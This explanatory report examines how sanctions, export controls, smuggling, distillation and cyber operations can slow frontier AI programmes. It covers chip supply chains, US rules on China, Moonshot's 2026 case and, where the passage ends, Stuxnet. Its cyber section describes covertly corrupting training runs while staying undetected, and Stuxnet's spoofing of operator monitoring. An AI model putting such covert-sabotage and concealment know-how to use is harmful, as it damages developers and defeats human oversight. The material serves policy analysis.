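# Sanctions, cyberattacks and sabotage against AI programmes, monitored and covert

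## What does an AI programme depend on, and what counts as interrupting it?

A frontier AI programme is a company's or state's effort to build AI systems at the limit of what current methods allow. Developers train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers, called weights. They then use similar chips to run the finished model. Governments now treat this work as a matter of national security. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, through anything from covert interference with training to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

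An interruption is any deliberate outside act that stops, slows or spoils the work of an AI programme (the targeted programme). Its effect depends mostly on which input it removes. Some inputs come from a single factory complex or firm and take years to replace. Others are files, which can be fully replaced from a backup in another city.

### Counting compute

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips, used to train and run models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second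 as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses figures from specification sheets, and real performance can differ from these.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts.

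### The chip supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far each step of the chain depends on a few suppliers. He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index,

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is each supplier's share of the market. A lone supplier gives 10,000 and four equal ones give 2,500. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing comes out at 1,410, high-bandwidth memory at 4,174, advanced packaging at 8,100 and leading-edge lithography at the ceiling. Concentration is mild where customers buy AI services and severe in the factories behind them.

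Chip design is the step with the most alternatives. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, on the estimate Akimitsu uses, but Google runs mostly on its own TPUs, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for design software. A finished design is a set of files that a designer can back up and a thief can copy, but both need a factory to turn it into chips.

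That factory usually belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which Epoch AI estimates controls about 90 percent of advanced-node fabrication. The often repeated figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic comes from a 2021 study. A leading fabrication plant, or fab, costs tens of billions of dollars. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds a less visible obstacle, the know-how needed to tune the process until enough chips on each wafer work. TSMC already had this know-how when it broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021, and it reached volume production there in late 2024. A state without it should expect to take longer.

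This step has some slack, though. The four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, while phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the rest. If part of the world's fab capacity shut down, AI firms could outbid phone makers for what remained. Logic dies also leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so AI chip deliveries could continue for about four months after a fab stopped.

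Advanced packaging joins the logic die to its memory. The dominant process is TSMC's CoWoS, which sets the pieces side by side on a thin, densely wired silicon layer, and TSMC does about 90 percent of this work. AI firms already use nearly all of this capacity, so they can't get much more by outbidding other industries. But an undamaged manufacturer can expand quickly. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put CoWoS output at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. That growth rate is for a firm with its engineers and suppliers in place, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a firm could rebuild after a strike.

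High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. By May 2026 all three had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027 in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). With no spare output, the loss of one maker would cut AI chip production almost in proportion to its share of HBM supply until someone built new production lines. The most likely new supplier is China's CXMT, which held 7 percent of the wider memory market in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) were watching how much of the money from CXMT's share offering would go into HBM.

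Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which chipmakers need to print the finest circuit patterns, are the hardest input in the chain to copy. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reported that each scanner has more than 100,000 components and costs roughly $200–300 million, and that ASML builds about 70 a year. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 reports 5,100 suppliers and over 44,000 staff, and the company's chief executive describes the newest generation of scanner as almost ten years' work.

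China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Sources told Reuters, as Jacobs relays in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, that a team in Shenzhen including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in early 2025, partly from second-hand components. It generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's history as their reference and put Chinese machines at commercial scale in the late 2030s. Their date is later partly because it is for a later milestone, since a first working chip can come many years before a reliable production machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still found China far behind ASML in October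 2026.

China holds a chokepoint of its own further up the chain. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu's analysis of what such a hold is worth starts from a standard result in cost theory:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln pᵢ = θᵢ

Here C is the cost of the product, pᵢ the price of input i, and θᵢ that input's share of the cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by a tenth of a percent, too little for anyone to notice. If gallium stopped arriving and stocks ran out, the chip could not be made at all. A supplier of a cheap, irreplaceable input therefore gains far more from being able to stop shipments than from raising the price.

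### Data centres, power and cooling

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of finished compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the compute they use and rent from cloud companies instead. A state could therefore interrupt either developer's work by targeting its cloud providers rather than the developer itself.

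Data centres are more scattered than their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, many of which do no AI work. A job can be moved to another site if that site has enough free chips of the right kind. Once a building with power is ready, newly delivered chips take weeks or months to bring into operation.

New power supply is slow to obtain. In the United States, a typical new generator waits about five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. A damaged data centre does not have to rejoin the queue for a connection if its substation and grid contract survive, but it may have to if it loses its power source. Cooling equipment is easier to buy because data centres of about one megawatt use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Sites of 10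 megawatts and up tend to need cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are bulkier and more exposed but are also available from an ordinary industrial market.

### What an attacker cannot easily destroy

The remaining inputs are people, methods, data and weights, and an outside state has much less hold over them.

Training methods are widely known. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample Akimitsu analyses, and American organisations released 68. Measured by developer, the concentration index was around 490, equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size. Nobody can withdraw a published method, and a laboratory that loses its building keeps whatever its researchers remember. Unpublished techniques are less widely known, but staff who change jobs take them along. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen brought their hardware knowledge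 with them, but not the mirrors and suppliers they also needed. Experienced staff are the one input in this group that money and backups cannot quickly restore. Nobody knows how long a programme would need to recover from losing its senior researchers.

Data and weights are files, so a developer can store copies in several places for a trivial fraction of the training cost. To destroy them, an attacker would have to reach every copy, including any kept offline. This is not feasible once a developer publishes its weights, because anyone may keep a copy. In July 2026, Chinese models with open weights accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models.

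Losing chips affects a programme differently from losing weights. A programme that loses its chips still has its best model, its data and its methods, but it cannot run the model at scale or train a successor until it finds new hardware. A programme that lost every copy of its weights but kept its chips could train the model again. Retraining would take roughly as much computing time as the final run, and less than the original project, because the team would already know which experiments had failed. If the weights are stolen, the owner still has them but no longer has exclusive use of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list protecting weights against theft among the measures that must start early, since a stolen model can run wherever there are chips for it.

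### Kinds of interruption and their results

States can interrupt a programme in three broad ways. Sanctions are legal restrictions on trade, finance or services with named firms or states. They include export controls, the licensing rules that govern sales of goods such as AI chips and chip-making machines. A cyber operation interferes through networks or software, either secretly, as when it corrupts a training run, or openly, as when it knocks a cluster offline. A physical attack destroys data centres, power supply or factories with drones, missiles or explosives. Sabotage overlaps with these categories. It is deliberate damage to equipment, data or output by insiders, agents or hackers, usually without admission of responsibility, and includes both hidden cyber operations and a technician ruining a cooling system.

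Unlike cyberattacks and sabotage, an export control acts only on new chips. It stops them from arriving and leaves the installed ones running. A programme cut off this way still falls far behind its rivals within a couple of years, because the industry has grown so fast. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI compute in existence. A physical attack can damage installed chips, and future supply as well if it hits a fab.

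The result of an interruption is separate from its means. An outage, a period in which systems do not work, need not cause delay, the postponement of a capability. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so a cluster that is down for two days can restart from the last saved state and lose little more than those two days. A project with spare time in its schedule may still finish on time. Permanently losing hardware is more serious. A run that needs 90 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 180 days on 50,000, if nothing else changes and the programme cannot use chips from its other work.

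Output is degraded when work continues but produces worse results, as when an intruder tampers with training data or introduces small numerical errors. The damage grows the longer it goes unnoticed, because the programme keeps using compute on a spoiled model and may then base decisions on it. Denial prevents a capability for as long as the interruption is kept up. It requires a chokepoint that the target can neither replace nor bypass, which is why ASML matters so much to the case for sanctions and why denial through the theft or deletion of weights looks implausible. Denial also takes continued effort, and if the sanctioning state relents or the target builds its own lithography scanner, the result is only a long delay.

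### Monitored, visible and covert programmes

An outside state's options also depend on what it knows. In a monitored programme, an outside party continuously checks declared equipment and its use. For example, under the 2015 nuclear agreement, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had regular access to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and instruments recorded enrichment levels. Any programme without such checks is unmonitored, but it may still be publicly visible, as large AI data centres are now. Outsiders can learn from building permits, company documents and satellite images where many of these centres are and roughly how much power they draw, but they cannot tell what the chips are computing. A covert programme's owner deliberately hides its existence or location, as Iran hid the enrichment site at Fordow until the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009.

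No rival state or international body appears to be monitoring any AI programme in this sense today. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the verification measures in eight schemes for international AI agreements, all of which are proposals. The most detailed on this point, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty that would start from the chip supply chain, because that chain is narrow and hard to replicate in secret. Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. Much of what follows about monitored AI programmes is therefore inferred from nuclear practice and proposed designs.

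Monitoring matters to an attacker largely because of breakout time, the time a programme needs to reach a prohibited capability once it decides to break its limits. In the nuclear case the usual yardstick is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and the negotiators of the 2015 agreement aimed to keep that at a year or more. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the time needed to complete a forbidden training run on chips the programme already has:

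T = C / (N × r × u)

C is the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each and u the share of that speed the run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for u. Four of the eight proposals cap training at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Runs at those limits would take the following times.

| Size of prohibited run | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
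|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9–10 months |

These are rough lower bounds, since they leave out preparation, failed attempts and the further training that makes a raw model useful. They vary widely with the ceiling. At the low ceilings, a large monitored site could break out before a foreign government had decided how to respond to the inspectors' report, while at the highest one the government would have months to respond. The ceiling is also only a proxy for the capability that worries people. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a programme's breakout time can shrink from one year to the next even if the programme adds no chips.

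## How far can sanctions and export controls slow an AI programme?

The best evidence comes from China. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has rewritten the rules almost every year since. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Yet their models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

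### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000. The first rules, of 7 October 2022, also took account of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that computed about as fast but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the replacement was performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area, which catches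 small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. The same revision extended licensing to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were using third countries as transit points. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which the US government banned in 2025 and cleared again later that year.

TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, outside ordinary US jurisdiction, but the foreign direct product rule requires a US licence for a foreign-made product if its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment and the product is going to a restricted buyer or country. Advanced fabs all use some American tools, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the rule that December. High-bandwidth memory,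 which Chinese processors need as much as American ones, has also required a licence since then. A Chinese designer could still try to order chips from a foreign fab through a front company, and the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out customer checks for fabs and packaging firms.

The controls on chip-making machines depend on allies, since ASML is Dutch and other important toolmakers are Japanese. In 2023 the United States extended the controls to equipment for certain chips below 16 nanometres, which Mondaq describes as an apparent attempt to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. Senators have proposed a bill that would press both countries to match American rules.

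The Entity List names companies and institutes that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often presumes it will refuse. To list a firm, BIS needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the firm acts against US security or foreign policy interests. It listed the AI developer Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, in January 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several units of the server maker Inspur followed in March, as Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reported. Some listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed and carried on. BIS wrote a rule that would extend each listing to any company at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China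 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that it could not import. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP of capacity (about 750 H100s) to a company headquartered in China. The requirement also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such a customer. If a data centre will not identify its users, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

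The threshold is low enough that the computing power still legal to rent is useful mainly for experiments and for running finished models. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s need about 13 months for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which is itself small by 2026 standards. A developer who spread one run across several sites, renting slightly less than the limit at each, would still break the rule, because it adds together the capacity of sites that share a workload. However, the rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, and shell companies can hide that.

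The US government has also restricted access to models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a January 2025 rule that placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Before the rescission, it used its general export powers to send Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company provided its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July 2026.

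Financial sanctions cut a firm off from money and partners. The strongest kind, blocking sanctions, freezes a firm's US property and bars Americans from dealing with it, and automatically covers any company of which it owns at least half. In October 2026 the State Department used a narrower law, on the theft of trade secrets, against the start-up Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. Zhisuan's founder is a former Google engineer whom a US jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), the penalties may include asset freezes and banking limits, and MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. The US had never before used this law against Chinese entities, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Such measures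 probably do little to a laboratory that raises its money in China. They matter more to investors and cloud companies that could lose American business.

### How soon each control has an effect

Losing rented compute, access to a foreign model or a bank account affects a developer within days, or within the 90 days that the November rule gives existing data centre operators to obtain licences. A ban on chip imports works more slowly because it only stops the programme from growing.

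Epoch AI finds that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A programme that buys nothing while a rival's compute grows at that rate has 40 percent of the rival's compute after one year and 16 percent after two, if they started level. Controls that leak have a milder effect. Suppose the targeted programme has a fraction f of its rival's compute and both grow by a factor g each year. The target then reaches the rival's present level after

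D = ln(1/f) / ln g

years. With g at 2.5, half the compute means a lag of nine months and a tenth means two and a half years. D measures a lag in hardware. The lag in capability can be much shorter if the target uses its chips better or borrows from the leader's work.

Controls on chipmaking machines take the longest to have an effect. A fab that is already equipped can keep making its current chips at about the same rate. The controls limit it later, when it can't buy the machines it needs to expand or to make better chips. China may not have its own EUV machines at commercial scale until the late 2030s. Without machine controls, a chip embargo would probably work only until the target country had built enough fabs.

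### How much compute China has

No outside party inspects Chinese data centres, so every total for China's computing power is an inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* adds up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds. A companion ChinaTalk piece starts instead from the workloads China's AI industry runs. On smuggling, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025), produced an estimate for 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and investigative reporting.

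| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | All compute available to China, from supply | 2.7 million H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk | The same, from demand | 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |

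These figures are more consistent than they seem. Five percent of a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents is about 1 million, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling gives under 2 million, and compute rented abroad probably accounts for much of the remaining gap to ChinaTalk's total. The agreement between the two ChinaTalk pieces is weaker support than it looks, because the demand-side estimate involves a good deal of guesswork and its author allows that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

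China's own chip production adds little so far. David Feith, in testimony arguing for the controls, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million for the United States. He adds that Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but that these tended to have many defects and went to many developers, which makes it hard to assemble them into one large training cluster.

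### Smuggling, renting and stockpiling

Smuggling of AI chips began as soon as the controls did. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia processors to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through the same two countries under false end-user papers. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that in both cases investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the chips could not report their location.

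Trade statistics suggest that such cases are a small part of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

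Enforcement is slow compared with the industry's growth. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. But BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 24 November 2026, when it also listed several Megaspeed affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A week earlier, President Trump had suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The law already allowed the listing, so part of the delay may have been political.

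For years, renting computing capacity abroad was the easier route for Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle and Google, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented foreign capacity to reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Those projections assumed that Chinese companies would still be able to rent capacity abroad.

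Legal renting also makes evidence of smuggling harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models and presented them as signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China. Even if the method is sound, it identifies only the type of chip and can't distinguish a Blackwell smuggled into China from one the developer rented abroad before the rules changed.

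Chinese firms have also stockpiled chips ahead of new restrictions, but stockpiling helps less with AI chips than with most embargoed goods. A developer whose needs grow 2.5-fold a year has to buy two and a half times this year's quantity to cover next year, and its rivals will be buying a better generation by the time it installs the last of those chips. Lithography machines and spare parts stay useful for longer.

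### Why the models lag by months and not years

An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. With those shares, the formula above implies a hardware lag of about 22 months, whereas the observed lag in models is about seven months. The comparison is crude because national totals do not show how much compute each laboratory devotes to its best model, but the difference between the two lags is large enough to need explaining.

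Part of the explanation is probably that training methods are public and that Chinese engineers have become good at economising. Another part, which has drawn the most attention, is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses its answers and reasoning as training examples. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. Both methods reduce the compute the developer needs to find out what a good answer looks like.

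In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Whenever it banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. By September it had attributed nearly 200 million suspect exchanges to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied for a tougher policy towards their Chinese competitors, so they are not neutral sources. These counts also don't show how much a model improved, and Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure this.

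Better evidence has come from attempts to stop distillation. In late November 2026 The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, said that Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5, partly because defences against distillation had become more effective. The report also said that Moonshot had slowed down for the same reason and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. So distillation seems to save something like months on a release, and a developer cut off from one source may find another. American companies can also strengthen these defences without a new law.

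### Did the controls slow China or hasten its own chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Nvidia held about 90 percent of China's AI compute before the restrictions. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that in 2026 Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market and foreign suppliers 21 percent, down from 34 percent the year before. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who sees growing confidence in Beijing about self-reliance. Chan notes that Xi Jinping regularly raised export controls with President Biden but seems hardly to have raised them in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials approved sales of an older Nvidia chip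 in December 2025 partly in the hope of slowing China's drive for independence.

However, market share is a weak measure of success when customers cannot buy the leading product. Huawei and its Chinese competitors can supply four-fifths of the Chinese market while Huawei makes 1 or 2 percent of what the United States does, because the controls have kept the market small. Chinese developers' behaviour is better evidence. They have paid smugglers' prices, rented computing capacity in Malaysia and taken legal risks to get American chips, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were a good substitute. When the November rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". According to The Business Times' source, Moonshot believes that computing capacity available in China could not replace what it rents abroad.

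The two claims are compatible. The controls have very likely reduced the compute available to Chinese developers since 2022, and they have probably also sped up the growth of a domestic industry that Beijing was already subsidising long before then. The length of the delay depends on whether that industry can catch up. Huawei's output is 1.5 percent of America's. To draw level in six years, it would have to double that percentage every year, which means raising production about fivefold annually if American output keeps growing at its present rate. This is hard to imagine soon, given Huawei's limited supplies of memory and lithography equipment. Faster growth would support the critics, especially if developers started to choose Chinese chips for their largest training runs when they had an alternative. If Huawei's output continued to grow no faster than the world's, China's share of compute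 would be stagnating, however large Huawei's share of the Chinese market became.

Russia is a poor second test of how far sanctions and export controls can slow an AI programme. Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying it in 2022, and it has no factories of its own that can make advanced chips. But war, lost foreign investment and the emigration of engineers affected Russian developers in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the damage to their work came from missing chips.

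### Retaliation

China can also press the United States to loosen its controls, most strongly through its hold on critical minerals. Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, of antimony in 2024 and of rare earths twice in 2025. Just Security, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths and has little buffer against a long interruption. Washington suspended its ownership rule for the Entity List as part of the truce, which suggests that this pressure works. At the September 2026 summit the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027 but made no progress on rare earths or chip controls, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026).

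Beijing has also copied American policy tools. A week after the October sanctions, its commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it bar foreign entities from trade with China and new investment there if it found they had infringed Chinese trade secrets. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that the ministry also promised unspecified countermeasures to the November chip rule. A government that expects retaliation has a reason to prefer narrow controls or to enforce broad ones loosely.

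### The H200 and Moonshot in 2026

The H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced its presumption against exporting such chips to China with case-by-case review. Conditions included testing in the United States, checks by the buyer on remote users, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Eligible chips also carried a 25 percent tariff. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic processors and reportedly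 feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

Some chips later got through. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese compute. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. For much of 2026, China's import policy therefore blocked chips that American law allowed. Beijing was apparently willing to accept a slower AI programme in the short term to secure buyers for its chipmakers.

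Moonshot's case shows the controls as applied to one developer. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, a model strong enough to set off a fall in American technology shares. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and improperly using Nvidia chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. BIS was already investigating whether Chinese firms, including Moonshot, had obtained restricted chips illegally. Moonshot said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the publication's technology editor doubted that sanctions could help, because nobody can stop software at a border. Analysts in CTech's *U.S. sanctions threat against Moonshot AI clouds planned China safety talks* feared that retaliation would prevent the September summit, but the summit went ahead and the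 two sides agreed to a dialogue on AI.

Neither the October sanctions nor the November additions to the Entity List named Moonshot, but the remote-access rule still affected the company because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, began looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies, and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot had released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to 12 months or more if the company lost all overseas compute, which would put the release of Kimi K4 around mid-2027.

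The rule would delay one developer, Moonshot, by around six months, according to a single anonymous source. Defences against distillation tightened at the same time and would account for part of any delay. Moonshot may also keep some foreign capacity through licences or intermediaries. Jefferies, an investment bank, thought the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year, while Nvidia expected no loss because it had a backlog of other orders. If Nvidia is right, many of the chips Moonshot loses will go to its competitors.

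## What can a cyber operation do to AI development?

A cyber operation can affect chips that are already installed, which export controls leave running. No public evidence shows that a state has slowed an AI programme this way, so most of the evidence below comes from nuclear programmes, laboratory experiments and one long accident at OpenAI.

A hidden attack degrades a training run's results, and an open one halts it. In either case the delay is roughly

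D = d + c + r

where d is the time between the intrusion and its discovery, c the work done between the last clean checkpoint (saved copy of the run) and the intrusion, and r the time the developer needs to find the cause, repair it and check the result. Operators notice a dead cluster at once, so in an open attack d is close to zero and the delay is mostly repair. Suppose instead that an intruder begins to corrupt a 90-day run on day 30 and the developer notices on day 60. The checkpoint from day 30 is still good, but 30 days of computing are gone. If finding the cause takes another ten days, the run finishes 40 days late.

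A covert attack has to stay undetected to keep working, which limits how much harm it can do per day. Operators notice severe corruption within hours. A mild fault that wasted a tenth of a cluster's work might go undetected for an entire training run, but it would lengthen a 90-day run to only 100 days.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program created by the United States and Israel, is the best documented attempt to slow a state's programme through hidden damage. It targeted Iran's Natanz plant, which enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), the developers registered internet addresses for controlling Stuxnet in November 2005, held a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 and had a Dutch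 agent install the program in Iran in autumn 2007. They needed someone to bring it in because the plant's control systems had no internet connection.

An early version of Stuxnet closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one section of the plant. It also took over the monitoring system so that operators saw nothing wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough of them to make the operators suspicious.

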